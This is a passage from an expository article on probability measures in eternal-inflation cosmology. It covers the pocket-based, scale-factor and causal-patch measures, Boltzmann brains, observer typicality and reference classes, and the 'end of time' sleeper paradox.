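The preference for small values of Q extends below the habitable range. When Q is below 10^−6, galaxies can still form from unusually large fluctuations, with a probability of about exp[−(10^−6/Q)²]. Multiplying this by e^(1/Q) gives a peak near Q = 2 × 10^−12, so typical observers would live in galaxies formed by extremely rare fluctuations in an almost perfectly smooth universe. In other models of inflation, the volume factor pushes Q towards its largest values instead.

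Garriga and Vilenkin found the same problem independently and proposed that the density variations come from a different field. In the curvaton model, this field has negligible energy during inflation but later dominates the universe, and when it decays, it passes its variations on to the radiation. Q is then unrelated to the amount of inflation, so the exponential preference disappears. A milder preference remains, since a Q of 10^−4 is still about 100 times more probable than the observed value. Garriga and Vilenkin suggest that one might accept odds of 1%, which seems reasonable for a single measurement. Alternatively, with three such fields, the distribution becomes flat on a logarithmic scale. The upper limit on Q for life might also be lower than 10^−4, if passing stars in denser galaxies sent comets into planetary systems too often.

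They also show that the prediction for Λ still holds in a modified form if Q varies. A larger Q makes galaxies form earlier, so the largest Λ that still lets them form grows in proportion to Q³. The predicted distribution of Λ/Q³ stays the same, and the observed value fits it well.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the pocket-based measure depend on a particular account of where galaxies came from. Feldstein and colleagues' alternatives also put conditions on the landscape. Inflation might start with a distribution so sharply peaked that it selects essentially one habitable vacuum, but then the chance of seeing a Λ as small as ours is between 10^−2 and 10^−9. Alternatively, the parameters that vary might change the amount of inflation without changing Q.

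The scale-factor cutoff needs no such conditions. Consider regions that undergo N e-folds of inflation inside their pockets. Their volume grows by e^(3N), but to finish inflating before the cutoff at t_c, they must start before t_c − N, when there were fewer of them. De Simone and colleagues multiply the two effects:

P(N) ∝ e^(3N) ∫ e^(γt) dt, up to t = t_c − N, ∝ e^((3−γ)N)

Since γ is only slightly less than 3, the two effects almost exactly cancel. Some regions decay while still inflating, which makes less inflation very slightly more likely. Extra inflation brings no advantage in the causal-patch measure either, because the patch's final size depends only on the vacuum energy. But the treatment of collapsed matter is a problem for the scale-factor cutoff here too. Under the original rule, Bousso and colleagues find that probability grows as Q^6 if both Q and Λ vary, so a universe with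 three times our Q and 27 times our Λ is 729 times as likely as ours.

Future measurements of the curvature of space could also test these measures. Inflation flattens space by a factor of e^(2N), so the pocket-based measure, which strongly weights long inflation, predicts that we will never detect any curvature. The rivals allow detectable negative curvature, depending on how much inflation is typical in the landscape.

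### Boltzmann brains

Empty space with positive vacuum energy has a temperature, which for our vacuum will eventually be about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. Random fluctuations at this temperature occasionally assemble complex objects, including brains with false memories of a life on Earth. Estimates of the rate are as low as exp(−10^120), but it is never zero. Almost all such brains would be surrounded by empty space. If we are typical observers, a theory in which these brains greatly outnumber ordinary observers therefore conflicts with the orderly world we see.

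Bousso and Freivogel applied an argument by the physicist Don Page to the pocket-based measure. Stars burn out, so only a finite number of ordinary observers will ever live in the comoving volume used for the observer weight. But if the vacuum decays slowly, the physical size of that comoving volume keeps growing exponentially, and the number of Boltzmann brains grows with it. The observer weight is then infinite, and Boltzmann brains infinitely outnumber ordinary observers. If even one such vacuum exists, vacua that decay quickly have zero probability.

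Vacuum decay can prevent the paradox only if it happens early. After about ten billion years in our vacuum, space expands too fast for bubbles of a new vacuum to overtake it. Every vacuum that can support observers would therefore have to decay by roughly the time its vacuum energy comes to dominate. Bousso and Freivogel point out that lifetimes in models of the string landscape are typically exponentially longer than that.

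Vilenkin agreed that the 2006 formula gives meaningless infinite answers once it includes Boltzmann brains. He proposed to subtract the constant rate at which the settled vacuum produces them:

f_j ∝ R³ ∫ [n_j(τ) − n_j^(eq)] a_j(τ)³ dτ

Here n_j is the number of observers that appear per unit volume and time, n_j^(eq) is its constant late-time value, a_j is the factor by which lengths have grown, and R is the comoving radius of the reference volume. The integral is now finite. The subtracted brains are counted in the other factor, p_j, along with everything else that a vacuum produces at a constant rate. A lone brain is thus a type of fluctuation, like a bubble, but with a weight of one. A bubble that supports life contains infinitely many observers, so the brain's relative weight vanishes as R goes to infinity.

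R cancels when one compares two types of bubble, but it decides the result when one compares brains with ordinary observers. Suppose brains form 10^100 times as often as habitable bubbles. If the reference volume in each bubble holds 10^50 ordinary observers, brains outnumber them by 10^50 to one. If R is 10^20 times larger, the volume holds 10^110 ordinary observers, and they outnumber brains by 10^10 to one.

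The order of the limits does not matter if brains are assigned sizes in the same way as pockets. The ratio of brains to bubbles then approaches a constant as ε goes to zero, and increasing R, before or after that limit is taken, drives the brains' share to zero. The share goes to zero because the two limits are separate. The size limit ε cuts off the count of brains, but each bubble above that limit contributes all its inhabitants, however late they live. The result in Guth's toy model also depended on whether late inhabitants were counted. If a single cutoff applies to both brains and ordinary observers, the ratio between them stays finite and depends on how often brains form.

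It is also doubtful whether the reply respects the principle that all observers count equally, which Garriga and colleagues had used to reject a simpler rule. Formally, each brain and each ordinary observer counts as one. But Vilenkin notes that brains may form at a higher rate for a while after a bubble appears, and the subtraction leaves this excess in the observer weight. Two brains with identical experiences can therefore count very differently, depending on whether they belong to the temporary excess or to the constant background. One could build this difference into the measure's definition, but it does not follow from equal counting. In a 2008 paper on Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff, written with De Simone and Guth, Vilenkin himself said that the pocket-based measure "seems to suffer from the Boltzmann brain problem".

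The two rivals avoid the problem if every vacuum decays faster than it makes Boltzmann brains. In the causal-patch measure, the relevant region has a fixed size at late times, and a single bubble of new vacuum can replace all of it. The vacuum therefore only has to decay before the first brain is likely to appear in the patch, which usually allows an exponentially long time. Under the scale-factor cutoff, ordinary observers appear in proportion to the rate at which new volume enters a vacuum, while brains appear in proportion to the volume it holds. That volume is roughly the inflow divided by the decay rate, so

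brains / ordinary observers ~ κ^BB / κ

where κ^BB is the rate of brain formation and κ is the decay rate of the vacuum, in the same units.

De Simone and colleagues find that the slowest-decaying vacuum must meet a much stricter condition. This vacuum holds so much volume that it must make brains more slowly than it jumps up to high-energy vacua, which probably means that it cannot make them at all. A vacuum with very simple physics might meet this condition. Bousso and colleagues cite evidence that vacua in the string landscape may generally decay fast enough, but a single exception, out of perhaps 10^500 vacua, could produce enough brains to outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse.

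### Light-cone time and equivalent measures

The two rivals, the scale-factor cutoff and the causal-patch measure, give similar results on these tests because they are closely related. Bousso and colleagues show that, as long as matter does not collapse, the scale-factor cutoff is equivalent to following a single path that starts in the slowest-decaying vacuum and counting events in a small, fixed physical volume around it. The causal-patch measure also follows a single path, but counts events out to the horizon.

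The causal-patch measure also has a global equivalent, which grew out of the 2006 method of sizing bubbles. A bubble's wall moves at nearly the speed of light, so the bubble's comoving size is essentially that of the future light cone of the event where it formed. In 2009 Bousso extended this from bubbles to all events. His light-cone time cutoff traces each event's future light cone back to the starting surface, counts only events whose light cones are larger than a given size there, and then lets that size go to zero. The same cutoff applies to a pocket and to the observers inside it, so the calculation has no separate reference volume.

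Later that year Bousso and Yang proved that this cutoff gives the same probabilities as the causal-patch measure if the path that defines the patch starts in the slowest-decaying vacuum. The two agree because an event belongs to a path's causal patch exactly when the path later enters the event's future light cone. The chance that a random path does so is the light cone's share of the comoving volume, which is the quantity that light-cone time measures. By 2011, Freivogel thought that only two or three distinct proposals remained, because other measures had turned out to be equivalent or to conflict with observation.

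The equivalence fixes the starting conditions that the causal-patch measure had left open, but it also removes some of the measure's advantages. A path that starts in the slowest-decaying vacuum needs a rare upward jump to reach a vacuum like ours, so the very uneven abundances that Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin found can again threaten the prediction for Λ. The path also spends an enormous time in its first vacuum, so the measure works only if Boltzmann brains cannot form there.

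## May we reason as typical observers if no measure is settled?

Every multiverse prediction depends on a measure and a reference class, the set of observers among whom we assume we are typical. The reference class might include all intelligent beings, or only those whose evidence matches ours. Either way it probably has infinitely many members, so we can't derive predictions from typicality without a measure.

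People who agree on the class can still disagree about the measure. The chain of vacua worked out earlier produces pockets of types A and B. Suppose both types contain equally many observers with exactly our evidence, who are about to measure a constant that differs between A and B. Even if everyone accepts that we are equally likely to be any of these observers, the probability of finding A's value is 21% under the 2006 rule, 33% under the 2001 rule, and 99.6% under the variant that Aguirre and colleagues suggested.

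A measure doesn't determine the reference class either. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, point out that even if string theory supplied a unique measure, we would still have to assume something about which observers we might be. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) therefore lists four ingredients of a prediction: a model of the multiverse, a measure, a rule for which of our data to take as given, and an assumption about typicality. The model might supply the measure, but it can hardly supply the rule about data or the assumption about typicality.

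### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, argue that a theory should not be judged less likely merely because it predicts many observers unlike us. They imagine two theories about the origin of life. One predicts that intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber humans, and the other predicts that there are no such beings. Nobody has yet looked for them. Suppose that the theories are equally plausible beforehand, and that the first predicts 10^12 Jovians, the figure Carroll uses in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). There were about 6.57 billion humans when Hartle and Srednicki wrote.

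If we are typical of all intelligent beings in the solar system, the chance of finding ourselves human is 1 without Jovians and about 0.0065 with them. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(Jovians | we are human) = (0.5 × 0.0065) / (0.5 × 0.0065 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.0065

If we reasoned as typical observers, we would be more than 99% sure that Jupiter is uninhabited without ever observing it. The alternative is to use only the fact that our data occur, meaning that 6.57 billion humans exist. If both theories give this fact the same probability, the chance of Jovians stays at 50%.

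Hartle and Srednicki call the first calculation a selection fallacy. The calculation would be correct if someone had drawn one being at random from the solar system and found a human, but nobody has done so. They add that if noticing one's own humanity were such a draw, the two of them would count as two draws, and the factor of 0.0065 would have to be squared. They also mention the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who argued in 1698 that because the Earth is typical, the other planets must have inhabitants and something like water.

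Their alternative has a high price in a large universe. They illustrate it with a universe that goes through N cycles, each of them either red or blue. Observers exist in any given cycle with probability p, and we see red. The probability that at least one observer sees red is

1 − (1 − p)^(N_red)

With 1,000 cycles and p = 0.5, this is practically 1 if all the cycles are red and 0.999 if only ten are. Seeing red is therefore almost no evidence for one theory over the other, whereas assuming we are typical among all observers would favour the all-red theory by 100 to 1. In an infinite multiverse, any theory that allows our data will usually predict that they occur somewhere. If we could use only that prediction, the observed cosmological constant could not count against any such theory.

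Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, objects that the probabilities of all the possible observations should add up to one. In the red and blue universe, "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be nearly certain, so their probabilities add up to almost two. Page finds that normalized probabilities favour typicality. Page agrees that a theory is not wrong merely because it makes us atypical; it only gives our observations a lower probability.

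*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes the claim that we have no evidence of being typical. It points out that anyone can compare their personal data with those of the world's population, and uses a thought experiment to extend the conclusion to observers on other worlds. The comparison is sound for humans because we already know a good deal about other humans, but we know nothing about the Jovians, which is why Hartle and Srednicki chose them.

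### Observers who share our evidence

Garriga and Vilenkin still assume that we are typical, but within a narrower class of observers. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), they define the ideal reference class for predictions as all observers who have the same information as we do. When these observers perform an experiment, the class splits according to the result, and the probability of a result is the fraction of the class that obtains it. Jovians know that they live on Jupiter, so they are outside the class and don't affect what we should expect to see next.

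Comparing the two theories is harder because they contain different numbers of observers. Garriga and Vilenkin adopt the self-indication assumption, which makes a theory more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. The Jovian theory contains about 153 times as many observers as its rival, so its probability relative to the rival's first rises by that factor. It then falls by the same factor when we take into account that we are human, which makes the two theories equally probable again.

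They acknowledge that the assumption is controversial. Nick Bostrom's objection to it is known as the presumptuous philosopher. If one of two otherwise equal theories predicts a million times more people, a philosopher who accepts the assumption will favour that theory by a million to one before anyone has done an experiment.

Srednicki and Hartle's later proposal is to test typicality like any other hypothesis. They describe who we might be by a probability distribution ξ, which they call a xerographic distribution, and test it together with the physical theory T:

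P(T, ξ | data) ∝ P(data | T, ξ) P(T) P(ξ)

The prior probabilities of T and ξ appear as separate factors because Srednicki and Hartle treat them as independent. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) identifies this independence as a crucial assumption. With it, we can compare different versions of ξ under the same theory. If ten of the 1,000 cycles are red, our data have a probability of 1% assuming we are typical of all observers, but nearly 100% assuming we are typical of those who see red.

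Srednicki and Hartle concede that the second assumption does better for a trivial reason. Narrowing the class to observers who agree with us can always raise the probability of data we already have. They therefore also ask whether the combination of T and ξ predicts new data. In a large enough universe, for example, some laboratories will measure a constant of nature and get the wrong value by chance. If we assume that our laboratory is typical, we expect the next measurement to agree with the earlier ones, and we can check whether it does. So Srednicki and Hartle also rely on typicality, at least among observers in the same situation.

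However, new data may not settle the matter. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) finds that different combinations of reference class and typicality assumption can lead to the same predictions. It also finds that when several theories of the multiverse are considered, assuming we are typical may not give our observations the highest probability.

### Theories that undermine their own evidence

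The choice of ξ matters most for Boltzmann brains. Srednicki and Hartle would let us keep a theory in which such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers if we also assume that we are atypical and live soon after a big bang. Together, the theory and the assumption make ordinary predictions, which support the assumption when they come true.

Carroll thinks this is cheating, because it picks out observers by a fact that they cannot check. A random fluctuation can produce a whole laboratory with a false record of the microwave background. Almost all observers who remember checking a moment ago that the background was still there would also be fluctuations. Carroll therefore considers only observers with exactly our data and assumes that we are equally likely to be any of them, following a proposal by Radford Neal called full non-indexical conditioning. On that assumption, if fluctuations dominate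 the universe, we are almost certainly fluctuations too.

But in that case our knowledge of physics is also a product of chance, and we have no reason to trust it. That knowledge was our only reason for believing in such a universe. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", a term he borrows from the philosopher David Albert, and proposes giving them a prior probability of practically zero. They could still be true, but nobody could have good grounds for believing them.

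Carroll's argument does not require us to be typical of all intelligent beings, so it implies nothing about the Jovians. It does require us to be typical of observers with our data. Otherwise, even if almost all such observers were fluctuations, it would not follow that we probably are fluctuations too. In an infinite universe the argument also requires a measure, because "almost all" then depends on how one counts. Carroll sets this problem aside, but it weakens his conclusion. If a theory is unstable under one measure but not another, a cosmologist could keep the theory and reject the first measure.

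### One Earth or two

Even in a finite world, typicality can be applied in more than one way. Freivogel imagines that God flips a fair coin and makes one Earth if it lands heads, or two Earths far apart if it lands tails. Before we find out whether there is another Earth, Freivogel puts the probability that there is one at 2/3, because he pools the inhabitants of both possible worlds before assuming that we are typical. On average, the coin produces half an Earth without a companion and one Earth with a companion. If we instead assume typicality separately within each world, the probability stays at 1/2.

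This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a coin to decide whether to wake a sleeper once or twice. If they wake her twice, they erase her memory in between. On waking, she has to say how likely it is that the toss was for two awakenings. Some philosophers count awakenings and answer 2/3, while others use the coin's odds and answer 1/2.

Pooling has the same effect as the self-indication assumption. The rules can be compared on the three finite examples, with equal prior probabilities throughout and, in the second example, a rival theory with ten red cycles out of 1,000:

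| Rule | Jovians exist | All cycles are red | A second Earth exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of all observers within each theory | 0.65% | 99% | 50% |
| Our data occur at least once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pool the observers of all theories first | 50% | 99% | 67% |

Pooling avoids the absurd conclusion about Jupiter and still lets us learn from the colour of the sky. But it favours larger populations without limit. Freivogel uses it to argue that if eternal inflation has any chance of occurring, we can ignore the alternatives, because only eternal inflation produces infinitely many observations. This is the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning with infinite odds, so anyone who rejects that reasoning should not accept this argument for the multiverse.

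### A coin toss that depends on the measure

In an infinite multiverse, the choice of measure can affect even the probability assigned to the result of a coin toss. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a person sleeps for a short or a long time. The person wakes with no clock in sight and wonders which it was. By common sense, each has a probability of 1/2.

If inflation is eternal, infinitely many people take part in this experiment, and a time cutoff counts only the awakenings that happen before t_c. Let the sleeps differ by one e-fold, and let the number of people going to bed grow as e^(3t). To wake before the cutoff, long sleepers must have gone to bed one e-fold earlier than short sleepers, when the population was smaller by a factor of Z = e^3, or about 20. The probability of a short sleep is therefore

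P(short) = Z/(Z + 1) ≈ 0.95

and it stays at 95% however late the cutoff. In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) add a further twist. Suppose the sleepers go back to bed without learning the answer, and all wake again just after the long sleep would have ended. The same cutoff now gives 50%.

Under the scale-factor cutoff, a realistic difference in sleep, such as eight hours, would change the odds by only about two parts in ten trillion. The paradox still matters because it is hard to see how the probability could change at all.

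In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues reason that the probability of a short sleep can change only if the sleeper learns something on waking. Waking teaches sleepers nothing if everyone eventually wakes, but if time really ends at the cutoff, some never do. Sleepers reach the end of time at a rate of about 3 per e-fold, so only e^(−3), or 5%, survive an extra e-fold. Those who wake learn that time has not ended yet. This is 20 times more likely after a short sleep, which gives the 95% probability that the sleep was short. Bousso and colleagues calculate a 50% chance that our time will end within 3.7 billion years under the causal-patch measure, or 3.3 billion under the scale-factor cutoff. They present this as a consequence of their assumptions and invite anyone who finds it incredible to reject one of those assumptions.

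Freivogel compares the situation to a population that grows exponentially until doomsday. If each generation is 20 times larger than the one before, about 95% of all the people who ever lived are alive on the last day, however late it comes. Bousso and colleagues describe two such civilizations. In one, a comet kills everybody. In the other, births stop and the last generation lives out its natural life. The records up to that point look the same in both, and only the full history shows whether the last generation's lives were cut short. Bousso and colleagues argue that eternal inflation has no such full history, because frequencies in an infinite set are undefined until one imposes a cutoff.

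The better-known doomsday argument starts instead from the assumption that we are typical of all the humans who will ever live. If so, we are unlikely to be among the very first, and humanity probably does not have a vastly more populous future. The self-indication assumption cancels this argument, just as it cancels the case against the Jovians. Another reply, from the astronomer Brian Lacki and summarized in *Annotated bibliography* (2023), keeps physical facts about the world separate from facts about our place in it. Neither reply helps with the end of time, which follows from the cutoff even when everyone agrees on the physical theory.

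Guth and Vanchurin deny that time has to end. For any even number N, half of the whole numbers up to N have doubles greater than N, but every whole number has a double. They also reject the claim that the probability can change only if some sleepers never wake. If every sleeper files a report on waking, a list ordered by bedtime alternates between short and long sleepers, while a list ordered by arrival may have two reports from short sleepers for each one from a long sleeper. As with the reordered whole numbers, the share of short sleepers changes even though both lists contain every report.

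This shows that a time cutoff is consistent, which is all Guth and Vanchurin claim. They know of no physical mechanism that would make it the right way to define probabilities, and they admit that a real end of time would at least explain why we should count only the events before it. Their reading also has odd consequences. Suppose the Higgs mass differs between pockets, and a physicist prefers one of two equally likely values. She could ask a friend to wake her soon after the measurement if it gives that value, and an e-fold later if it does not. On waking, she should be 95% confident that the measurement gave the value she wanted.

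Guth and Vanchurin explain that she has not influenced the particle. At any given clock time after both alarms, the two values are equally likely. The 95% arises because the cutoff includes far more copies of her early in the experiment than later. This accounts for the 95%, but it does not explain why she should base her beliefs on the mix of copies before a cutoff. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox as an argument against every measure based on a geometric cutoff.

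### Counting whole histories

The pocket-based measure keeps the answer at one half. The observer weight f_j of Garriga and colleagues includes everyone who ever lives in the reference volume. Half of the sleepers in that volume sleep for a short time and half for a long time. Barring accidents, they all wake up within the history that the measure counts. Each type of pocket therefore contributes equally to both results:

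P(short) = Σ_j (p_j f_j / 2) / Σ_j p_j f_j = 1/2

The number of pockets still grows exponentially, but this no longer makes short sleeps more likely, because the size limit removes whole pockets and never falls between a person's bedtime and their awakening. The physicist's scheme also fails, because the odds of each Higgs mass depend on the abundance of pockets with that mass and the number of observers in them, and her alarm clock changes neither.

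Bousso and colleagues recognize that a cutoff would avoid the end of time if it never cut through an observer's life, but they doubt that a well-defined rule could achieve this. They do mention one measure without an end of time, from Winitzki (2008), *A volume-weighted measure for eternal inflation*. It considers only histories in which the total volume where inflation ends is finite, so none of them needs to be cut off.

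Counting whole histories also causes the pocket-based measure's problem with Boltzmann brains. A time cutoff can avoid this problem, but it excludes some of the long sleepers. Vilenkin's amendment doesn't change how ordinary sleepers are counted, so heads and tails remain equally likely.

It may be impossible for a measure to satisfy every reasonable demand. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (Olum 2012) proposes two minimal axioms, meant to prevent a measure's probabilities from changing from one second to the next without a reason, and proves that no measure obeys both in a toy model. Some cases of eternal inflation do allow measures that obey both, but Olum finds these measures undesirable for other reasons, and they fail once bubbles can collide.
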